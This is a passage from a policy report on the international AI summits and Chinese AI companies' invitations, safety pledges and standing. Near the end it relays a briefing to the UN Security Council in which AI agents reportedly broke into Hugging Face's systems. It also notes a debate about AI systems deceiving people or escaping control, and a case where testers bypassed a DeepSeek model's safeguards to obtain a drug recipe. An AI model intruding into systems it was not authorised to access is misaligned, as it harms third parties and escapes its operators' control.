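# AI summit invitations and international standing for Chinese AI companies

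## What are the AI summits, and who decides which companies attend?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Four have taken place since 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and a fifth will take place in Switzerland in June 2027. The summits have no treaty or permanent organisation behind them, but they produced the first set of safety promises signed by AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. Chinese companies have been invited since the first summit, and three have signed the promises.

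### From safety to adoption

Britain hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. It focused on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text about cooperating on AI risks.

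South Korea and Britain jointly ran the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The hosts kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. France called the third, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, interpreted "action" as AI adoption. By then safety was a topic within one of five workstreams, according to Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The US Vice President, JD Vance, opened an attack on burdensome regulation at the Paris meeting by saying "I am not here to talk about AI safety", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

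India's AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to the calendar in Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit*. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, from the organisers of a later panel on the series, describes India's ambition as democratising AI across 100 nations, which is promotional language but fits the pattern.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo, that each summit's focus has largely followed the host country's priorities. This matters for any plan to use the summits for safety, because a government that hosts one to attract AI investment or spread the technology has less reason than Britain had in 2023 to use its invitations to encourage safe conduct.

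### The host writes the guest list

Unlike most international processes, the AI summits began without an organisation behind them. The annual UN climate conferences, for instance, have a secretariat that a treaty created, but the AI summits have no membership and no office to apply to. Velasco and colleagues, who held a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, wrote that the host "has typically held the prerogative to determine participation".

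The summits do recur, but in July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, still found informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, had been more generous, saying the summits had turned from ad hoc gatherings into a structured, recurring process.

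Hosts have chosen very different sizes for their summits. Matt Clifford, a leading figure in planning the Bletchley summit, said it would have only about 100 attendees because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023). France invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people to the Paris summit, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. An invitation to Paris was therefore much less exclusive, and presumably less prestigious, than one to Bletchley.

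Velasco and colleagues set out four ways to decide who attends: leave the choice to the host, fix a membership by agreed criteria, combine a core group with the host's guests, or let in every country. They favoured a core track on advanced AI and suggested choosing countries for it by their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation. They would also include the leading AI labs in that track, perhaps as observers.

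All of those criteria describe countries. For companies, the memo offers little beyond the word "leading", and none of the proposed criteria concern how a company has behaved. Velasco and colleagues thought companies would be somewhat easier to choose than countries because only a handful of firms work on advanced AI. Britain's experience suggests it is harder than they thought. The British government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 names in its company group, from OpenAI and Anthropic to Sony, Palantir and the trade association techUK.

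The host's discretion both helps and hinders anyone who hopes to use invitations as leverage, because a host can impose a condition on companies without asking any other government, but the next host can drop it just as easily.

### Inviting China and inviting a Chinese company

Inviting a state is different from inviting a company based there. For the Bletchley summit, Britain listed China under governments, Alibaba and Tencent under companies, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences under academia.

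It is still a little unclear how Britain treated the Chinese government on the summit's second day. The National (2023) reported beforehand that the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, planned two smaller sessions, one for a small group of governments and international bodies and the other for companies at the forefront of AI. The broadcaster eNCA reported that China was not invited to that day's more sensitive discussions, which took place largely behind closed doors. China's science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the ministerial meeting. The Japan Times (2023) carried that claim, and noted that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and that China did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Both accounts could be partly right, since a delegate can attend a meeting without the host publicly acknowledging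 it, but a guest who wants recognition gains much less from attending that way.

At the Seoul summit, a Chinese company went further than its government. Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, was among the companies that signed safety commitments on the first day. China's government joined the next day's discussions in person, but the British government's closing release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not list China among the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement with the European Union. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names the ten countries whose leaders agreed the declaration with the EU, and China is not among them either.

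On paper, a summit host can get a promise from a company without first getting one from the company's government, though this leaves open how free a Chinese company is to agree.

### Four grades of seat

A seat here means any invited place at a summit or similar forum, and seats differ a lot in what comes with them. Velasco and colleagues describe a scale of involvement for countries, from observing to negotiating and signing the final text. A similar scale works for companies.

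The most basic level of participation is attending. The company is on the list of attendees, and its staff can meet the host's other guests in person.

Speaking is worth more than attending alone because it puts the company's views on the official programme, although much depends on the slot. Critics writing for Brookings complained that civil society groups were relegated to last-day slots in off-centre rooms. They also objected that almost half of the speakers at the previous year's AI for Good summit, a related event run by the ITU, came from technology companies.

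Companies also meet officials in closed sessions. At Bletchley the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, and Clifford said afterwards that participants had put some "tough questions" to the AI companies present, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. Companies can try to influence officials in these sessions, but officials can also press them on what they are doing.

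A company that signs a pledge makes promises about safety, which a host need not ask for when it grants attendance, a speaking slot or a closed session. Companies can also sign without attending the summit. The official page for the Seoul pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the British government added further organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, almost nine months after Seoul and three days before the Paris summit opened.

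### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. Velasco argued that a more state-focused forum such as the G7 or G20 could not have produced such a pledge, which is a fair argument for inviting companies.

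The central promise was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework sets out how the company measures severe risks, which risks it will not accept and what it will do if they arise. The full text of the commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

Most of the substance is in the first group, on managing risk:

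- Signatories assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They explain how they chose these thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them.
- They describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by securing its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).
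- They lay down a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, under which they go on developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the line.

If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The remaining paragraphs cover accountability and openness. Companies assign internal roles and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are doing it, and explain whether and how outsiders such as governments and academics help check it. Signatories also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

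On paper this is a serious promise, and the clause about not developing a model at all goes further than one might expect from sixteen competitors. But the commitments also leave companies considerable discretion. Each company defines its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could argue that they do not yet apply to it. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

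Companies should still share such withheld details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. The text does not entitle a British or Swiss host to see the unpublished details, which would make it hard for the host to verify what a Chinese signatory has done.

The commitments are explicitly voluntary. The text provides for no penalties, inspectors or complaints procedure, and a company that ignores its promises does not lose its place at a later summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the summits' international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that when the British technology ministry was asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson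 replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date. At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so.

### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland announced at the New Delhi summit that it would host in 2027, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The 2027 summit will take place on 21 and 22 June at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government has appointed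 Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the summit.

The Swiss seem to want something more durable than another one-off event. Federal Councillor Albert Rosti spoke of establishing stable and effective processes for international dialogue, as reported in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The government will allow sponsors to help cover the cost of about CHF6 million, but they may not exert undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

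The published plans contain little detail about companies. BAKOM lists the private sector among the participants and opens the preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, to businesses. Its August 2026 announcement sets no safety or other conditions for companies to attend.

In the consultations behind ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), respondents repeatedly asked for transparency about how the organisers select participants and set the agenda. A published safety requirement for companies would partly meet this request. But respondents also wanted a more inclusive summit, with stronger participation from the Global South, and a requirement that kept companies out could make it less inclusive.

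### Standing, and what a host might get for it

A company invited to a summit may gain standing, among other things, meaning that foreign governments, peers and the public recognize it as a party whose presence and views count. The host can offer this because it alone decides who comes. In return, it might want safety conduct that is burdensome for the company, such as testing a model properly before release, publishing the results, or holding back a product that turns out to be too dangerous. The Seoul commitments describe such conduct in some detail, but a company's invitation to the next summit does not depend on it. Could a host make invitations depend on such conduct, and so get a Chinese company to do things for safety that it would not otherwise have done?

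## Which Chinese companies have been invited, and what did they do?

A host can make an invitation conditional only if it wants the company to attend. At least seven Chinese companies have either signed the Seoul commitments or reportedly been invited to one of the meetings below. But most of the companies that hosts are known to have invited as guests have not signed the commitments.

The evidence varies a lot in quality. Britain published a guest list for Bletchley, but much of what we know about the later meetings comes from the press and, for the UN Security Council, from unnamed sources. The Council offered companies a similar kind of seat in September 2026, though it is not part of the summit series.

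| Forum | Chinese companies invited | Who attended | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Alibaba and Tencent (confirmed) | Both were on the host's list of confirmed attendees | Nothing known; neither is named in the testing agreement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu, at least to sign (confirmed); others unknown | Unknown | Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments (confirmed) |
| Additions to the Seoul list, February 2025 | No meeting | No meeting | MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments (confirmed) |
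| Paris, February 2025 | DeepSeek's founder (reported); others unknown | DeepSeek's founder apparently stayed away; others unknown | Nothing known |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India invited China (reported); company invitations unknown | Almost no Chinese presence (reported) | No Chinese company among the nine named signatories; full list unconfirmed |
| UN Security Council, September 2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot (reported, one unnamed source) | Probably neither spoke | No company pledge reported |

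### Bletchley: two guests outside the testing agreement

Alibaba and Tencent, large internet groups that also develop AI models, were the two Chinese companies at Bletchley. Britain's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit*, also included Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, under academia and civil society. Of the 40 organisations in the industry group, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). China's two places look modest by comparison, but few other countries had more.

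Britain last updated the list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, so it shows who had confirmed rather than who attended. It is also hard to tell what either company contributed, because the published record of the first day, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), summarises the points and themes discussed rather than what each participant said. The discussions took place in roundtables on subjects such as the misuse of frontier AI.

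At Bletchley, companies mainly agreed to safety testing, which a group of governments and companies discussed on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China or any Chinese company.

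In its statement on the whole summit, the UK government was careful to attribute the agreement to "a number of countries" and the companies developing frontier AI. They agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, partly through AI safety institutes, the government bodies set up to evaluate advanced models.

Of the 27 governments on Britain's guest list, 18 do not appear in the testing statement, including China, India, Brazil, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. South Korea's government does appear, but the two South Korean companies at the summit, Naver and Samsung, do not. China's absence therefore doesn't show that Britain decided to keep it out, although reports that Britain kept China away from the day's more sensitive discussions point that way. Britain may have been selecting the developers it considered most advanced, the governments it trusted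 most, or some of both.

Either way, Alibaba and Tencent had places at the summit, and there is no record of anyone asking them to let a government test their models. They missed some of the recognition that the inner group received, but they also avoided the only burdensome promise. For a host interested in safety, this was a poor exchange, because two Chinese companies got seats and the host apparently got no safety conduct in return.

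### Seoul: one signature from a company that was not at Bletchley

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. It had not been on the Bletchley list. Alibaba and Tencent were on that list, but neither signed the commitments.

The hosts clearly thought Zhipu's signature was worth having. In its press release, the UK government called the agreement a world first, with companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. It singled out companies from China and the United Arab Emirates when it described the promise to hold back unsafe models. Without Zhipu, Britain and South Korea could not have claimed Chinese participation. A Chinese company that is asked to sign may therefore have some bargaining power, particularly if it is the only one willing.

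The release covers signatures, so it does not show who was in Seoul or how many other Chinese companies the hosts approached. If the hosts asked ten Chinese developers and nine refused, the pledge was unattractive to most of them, but if the hosts asked only Zhipu, its signature is little evidence about the others.

Eight months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, contrasted the commitments' widespread support among leading Western developers with the Chinese companies that were "conspicuously absent". Carnegie saw the commitments as a way to build an informal industry consensus on the minimum measures needed for frontier AI. One signatory from China, which has the second-largest AI industry, is a weak basis for such a consensus.

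### Two late additions before Paris

MiniMax and 01.AI, two Chinese start-ups that develop their own models, joined the list on 7 February 2025, raising the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the change when the British government updated its document and described it as a significant increase.

MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit with only a weekend left, which was odd timing unless they had already been preparing one privately.

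The companies may have signed then because they wanted to be on the list when the world's officials and AI companies met in Paris. If so, it would be slight evidence that Chinese companies will sign a safety pledge for the sake of standing. But there is no public sign that France asked for their signatures or offered them anything in exchange, and Britain, which updated the list, was not the host. The companies may also have finished their internal approvals that week.

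MLex also noted that Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in MiniMax. The two Bletchley guests therefore own part of a company that has signed, although MiniMax's promise does not bind its investors.

### Paris: an empty chair and a new association

The Paris summit came a few weeks after DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, became famous worldwide for a cheap and capable reasoning model. Press reports at the time said that France had invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and he does not appear to have gone, but neither point is confirmed. It is unclear which other Chinese companies came. At such a large summit, a few Chinese executives could easily have attended without attracting much notice.

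The better documented Chinese contribution came from a group of universities and research institutes, which used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and it gives foreign officials a contact on AI safety in China. But the association does not train commercial frontier models, and its presence in Paris did not commit DeepSeek or any other developer to anything.

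### New Delhi: a different kind of pledge

India invited China to the February 2026 summit and China confirmed that it would take part, but reports from New Delhi described almost no Chinese presence. This was at least partly because Chinese New Year fell on the summit's second day.

Companies did sign something in New Delhi. On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary pledge in two parts. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories:

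- Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta from the United States
- Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI from India

No Chinese company is on that list, but there may be other signatories, since Telecomlive wrote that the pact "includes" these nine. A Chinese signatory would be surprising, though, given how few Chinese participants came.

The content of the pledge probably matters more than the missing names. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the first part, under which companies work together on evidence about how people really use AI, to help governments make policy. Vaishnaw had jobs in mind as one of the policy issues, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The second part is about evaluating models in more languages and cultural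 contexts.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the two New Delhi commitments under the heading of safety commitments, which seems generous. Nothing in their descriptions resembles the Seoul promises on severe risks, although a model that works badly in Tamil or Bengali can certainly harm people. A company could keep both commitments without having a safety framework.

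The pledge fits the summit series' drift away from safety. Singh, in the Carnegie essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, considered that drift decisive by the time of the New Delhi summit. A future host that required companies to have signed the summit commitments would need to say which ones, because otherwise a company could qualify with a pledge to share usage statistics.

On the sidelines of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that Fortune described as intended to counter Chinese AI efforts. There is no evidence that this kept any Chinese company away. But Britain and South Korea were already members, so three of the four governments that have hosted a summit now belong to a technology alliance aimed partly at China, and a Chinese company might reasonably wonder how neutral such hosts are.

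### The Security Council: two reported invitations and no reported speech

As president of the UN Security Council in September 2026, France convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. It was the Council's 10,228th meeting, according to the official schedule cited in a Chinese news report published that day, 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026).

Two sources told Reuters beforehand that DeepSeek would be among the companies briefing the UN Security Council (*DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, Reuters via The Straits Times). One said that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, including Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, had been invited to make statements. The same source said that Liang did not plan to attend, but warned that plans could change at the last minute. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters.

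A French official gave a different picture on the day before the meeting, as reported in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The official listed four speakers to brief the Council at the start of the session:

- Yoshua Bengio, for the UN's independent scientific panel on AI
- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by video
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, also by video

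On the 23rd, the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, was still reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to attend. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited Chinese experts who saw the invitation as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role in global discussions on AI. The article attributed the news about the two companies to Reuters, so it does not independently confirm the invitation. It does show that an invitation can produce favourable coverage at home before anyone has spoken.

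Accounts from after the meeting match the French official's list. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, a Reuters story carried by Arab News, reported that executives from three companies had briefed the Council. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's official news agency Xinhua, named the same four invited speakers as the French official. The only Chinese speaker they mentioned was Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN. Their report is the stronger evidence, because Xinhua would have had good reason to report a speech by DeepSeek.

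DeepSeek and Moonshot very likely did not address the Council, though press reports of a long meeting can leave speakers out. Either company might also have sent a written statement or attended without speaking. The Council's verbatim record would show who spoke, but probably not what became of the invitations. The companies may have declined, the offer may have been for something less than a briefing, or Reuters' source may have been wrong.

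A statement from either company would have been newsworthy. Reuters noted that the heads of China's leading developers have rarely spoken in public about AI systems deceiving people or escaping control, and had said little since the debate intensified in the United States that month. The American executives spoke about this subject. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman argued that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

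A Chinese model did come up at the meeting. Delangue said that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, his company defended itself with the help of a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, a longer version of the Reuters story, includes this account. The compliment is mixed from a safety point of view, but it was public praise for a Chinese model in front of the Security Council, and no Chinese company had to attend or promise anything to get it.

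At least one Council member, Russia, does not want companies involved in such decisions. Its deputy representative said that states should decide on controls at the national level and that the dialogue should be between governments, according to 尚 and 谭. A summit host does not need Russia's consent, so it can attach conditions to a seat more easily than the Council can.

### Prominence seems to have counted for more than promises

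Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot are the Chinese companies that hosts have invited, or reportedly invited, as guests. None of them has signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed them, but none of the three appears on the Bletchley list or in the reports about the Security Council.

The simplest explanation is that hosts invite the companies they have heard of. Alibaba and Tencent were the obvious Chinese technology companies in 2023, and DeepSeek was the obvious Chinese AI developer after January 2025. Hosts do not seem to have applied a stricter rule to other companies. Hugging Face briefed the Security Council without having signed the Seoul commitments, though these would not suit it well because it is mainly a platform for other developers' models.

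This pattern rests on very few cases, and missing records could change it. Zhipu may well have had a place at the Seoul summit, and any of the three signatories could have been among the many guests in Paris. Even so, no host is known to have given a Chinese company a place because it signed, or refused one because it did not.

If a host began requiring a signature, the three Chinese signatories would already meet that part of the condition. The pressure would fall on companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hosts have been keenest to invite. DeepSeek's founder seems to have passed up both Paris and New York even though those invitations had no conditions.

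## What does a seat bring a Chinese company?

A seat could bring a Chinese company prestige, access to foreign officials and some say in the agenda. The evidence is strongest for prestige and much weaker for the other two. Even the effect on prestige looks small compared with what Chinese companies have gained from their models and their own government.

Zhipu is the most useful case because it signed the Seoul commitments more than eight months before any other Chinese company and has since listed in Hong Kong, which made much of its financial information public.

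### Zhipu beside Google and Microsoft

A summit gives a company prestige mainly by association. Few foreign ministers or fund managers could have judged Zhipu's GLM models in 2024, but they could see that two governments had put the company on the same short list as OpenAI and Google. An outsider might treat that choice as a recommendation, since the hosts had presumably done some checking.

The press coverage followed this pattern. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* named the company alongside two of the largest firms in the world, and MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and China’s Zhipu.ai among expanded signatories* did much the same. Zhipu was much smaller, with 2023 revenue of about RMB125 million ($17 million). Of everything Zhipu gained after May 2024, this publicity is the easiest to attribute to Seoul, because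 the articles were reporting the signing itself.

Zhipu already had well-known backers, though. A Reuters story about the pledge, carried by The Hindu, identified the company by its investors, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi. Anyone in the technology business who recognised those names had less need for a British minister to vouch for Zhipu.

A signatory can also use the pledge in its advertising. G42 (2025), the Emirati signatory, listed its Seoul signature first among the highlights when it announced its safety framework.

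Zhipu seems to have emphasized its signature on the Seoul commitments less when it was selling shares. Before the listing, it gave investors a table of its major awards and recognitions, which ranges from a State Council prize to an "Excellent Product Award" from a Chinese trade fair but leaves out the commitments. Zhipu did advertise its products as secure, but as evidence it cited a standard test in which one of its smaller models rarely made things up (a low "hallucination rate"). This measures accuracy, which has little to do with the severe risks in the Seoul commitments.

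Zhipu may have left the signature out because a pledge is not an award, and because lawyers tend to dislike putting voluntary promises in front of investors who might later sue. But if the signature had been a strong selling point, Zhipu would probably have mentioned it alongside the trade fair.

### Foreign money and foreign customers

Zhipu depends heavily on investors. It spent about RMB2.2 billion on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue, so even a small increase in investors' confidence would help it a lot.

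The most prominent foreign investor is Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a newsletter aimed at policymakers in Washington, reported that the fund had joined a $400 million funding round. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) described the round as recent in June 2025, but neither account gives its date, so the investment may have come before the Seoul summit. Even if it came afterwards, a deal of this size takes months to negotiate, so the investment is weak evidence that the summit had an effect.

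OpenAI is also a rival that sells to some of the same governments, and its numbers should be read with some caution. It put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion, but Zhipu reported raising just under $1.2 billion from all its investors in eight rounds before the listing. OpenAI may have counted money that local governments had promised but not yet paid.

The claims about foreign governments are more relevant here, because a company might meet their officials at a summit. OpenAI wrote that Zhipu was offering AI systems to governments and state-owned firms in Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The package included national language models, hardware made with Huawei and advice on governance. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI* (2025) went further, reporting that Zhipu provides such systems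 in five of these countries.

There is a big difference between offering and providing, and Zhipu's accounts fit the weaker claim better. They break down by region its revenue from systems installed on customers' own premises, which made up about 85% of all its revenue in 2024:

| Period | Mainland China | Southeast Asia | Hong Kong and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RMB112.6 million | None | None |
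| 2024 | RMB262.5 million | RMB1.1 million | RMB0.4 million |
| First half of 2025 | RMB143.0 million | RMB17.9 million | RMB0.9 million |

Zhipu's Southeast Asian revenue in the first half of 2025, about $2.5 million, was the same, to the nearest thousand yuan, as its revenue from a single customer, a telecommunications company in Malaysia. This breakdown excludes cloud services and would not show free pilot projects. Still, it does not look as if Zhipu was already earning much from governments across Asia, the Gulf and Africa.

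The timing fits a Seoul effect, because Zhipu's first foreign revenue of this kind came in the year it signed. A signature would also help Zhipu present itself as a "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" alternative to American suppliers, which is how OpenAI described its sales pitch. The same newsletter mentions a content safety laboratory in Dubai. But neither OpenAI nor Reuters connects any of these projects to Seoul, and Zhipu had other things to offer, such as Huawei's hardware and capital from the Gulf. The signature may have made some meetings a little easier, but it is unlikely to have decided many contracts.

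### The Entity List and the Hong Kong listing

Eight months after Seoul, on 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to buy goods, software and technology that fall under US export controls. According to OpenAI, the stated reason was that Zhipu's research was advancing China's military modernisation.

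Zhipu's safety pledge evidently did not protect it, though this is not quite a fair test because the pledge does not cover who a company's customers are. A company could keep every Seoul commitment and still work for its country's armed forces. Zhipu's case does show how narrow the recognition was. A foreign official who looked into the company after January 2025 would have found two governments presenting it as a responsible developer and a third treating it as a security threat. Many officials would give more weight to the third government's view.

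The designation apparently did not deter other Chinese companies either, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list three weeks later. They may have hoped that signing would offer some reassurance, or they may have thought that export controls and safety pledges were unrelated.

Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on the restricted American products, and that the listing by the Commerce Department had done no material harm to its business. Its fundraising supports this, at least on the financial side:

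- In December 2025 it priced its Hong Kong share offering at a valuation of HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).
- The offering raised over HK$4.3 billion ($552 million), and the shares closed 12.4% above the offer price on their first day, as reported in Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*.
- In July 2026 it sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale.

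Yicai Global also reported that international investors applied for more than 15 times the shares available to them. That figure is a poor measure of foreign demand, because the international part of a Hong Kong offering is also open to institutions based in Hong Kong. US investors could not buy shares in the offering.

It is difficult to see any effect of the Seoul summit in this. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), an article on the city's website, attributed foreign investors' interest in Chinese developers to open-source models, good performance and low cost. A city government promoting a local success would have had good reason to mention international recognition for safety if it thought investors cared about it. In *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), a press release from Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has set up, the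 company's chairman, Liu Debing, thanked the Hong Kong government and the park for their support.

Zhipu's own products are a better explanation for its growing reputation abroad. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, a model that anyone can download, and told investors that it became the most popular new release on Hugging Face within 48 hours. By the time of the listing, it claimed over 45 million downloads of its open models. The company chose these statistics to impress investors, but they reflect foreign attention that does not depend on summit invitations.

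### What a comparison with Moonshot would show

All of this happened to one company. Zhipu signed, and later found foreign customers, was sanctioned and raised a lot of money. Most of these things could have happened even if it had not signed, at a time when interest in Chinese AI was rising generally.

Comparing Zhipu with a similar company that did not sign would help show whether signing in Seoul made a difference. Moonshot is a reasonable candidate, since it is also a Chinese start-up with money from Alibaba and has released capable open models. The comparison would cover foreign investment, sales to foreign governments and invitations to official meetings, before and after May 2024. If Moonshot's figures rose about as fast as Zhipu's, the signature probably did little. The case for a Seoul effect would be much stronger if Zhipu pulled ahead mainly with foreign governments, and not with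 developers who only care how well a model works.

MiniMax and 01.AI provide a second check. They signed in February 2025, so a real effect should appear later for them than for Zhipu. That delay would help separate the effect from general excitement about Chinese models, but the check is weaker because excitement about DeepSeek peaked at almost exactly the time they signed.

Neither comparison would be conclusive. Zhipu earns most of its money from institutions, so it had more reason than a consumer business to want governments' approval. It may have signed because it was already planning to sell abroad, in which case the plan explains both the signature and the sales. With so few companies, one large contract could change the result.

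A rough comparison of invitations doesn't favour signing. Moonshot was invited to the Security Council, so its lack of a signature does not seem to have counted against it, though Zhipu may have been invited too.

### DeepSeek became famous through its models

DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample because the order of events is clear. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the company as a little-known start-up until one model release in January 2025 caused shock around the world. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments. The reported invitation to Paris came after the release, so the summit did not create DeepSeek's standing. If anything, the organizers were trying to benefit from it.

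DeepSeek's reputation for safety can't explain its fame either. Singer noted that testers had easily got around the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. Governments still wanted to meet the company. The month before its breakthrough, however, DeepSeek had joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing the AIIA commitments, domestic safety pledges coordinated by China's AI Industry Alliance.

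DeepSeek also gained recognition quickly at home. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report, and DeepSeek did not need a foreign host to get that invitation. For a company in Hangzhou, meeting the premier is probably more valuable than meeting a foreign technology minister.

Few companies can plan on a success as large as DeepSeek's. For a developer that is good but not famous, as Zhipu was in 2024, appearing on a list with Google may be one of the easier ways to get noticed abroad. Summit prestige is therefore probably worth most to second-rank companies and least to the leaders. That would make it a weak incentive for the companies that matter most to a host concerned mainly with the safety of the most capable models.

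### Access to foreign officials

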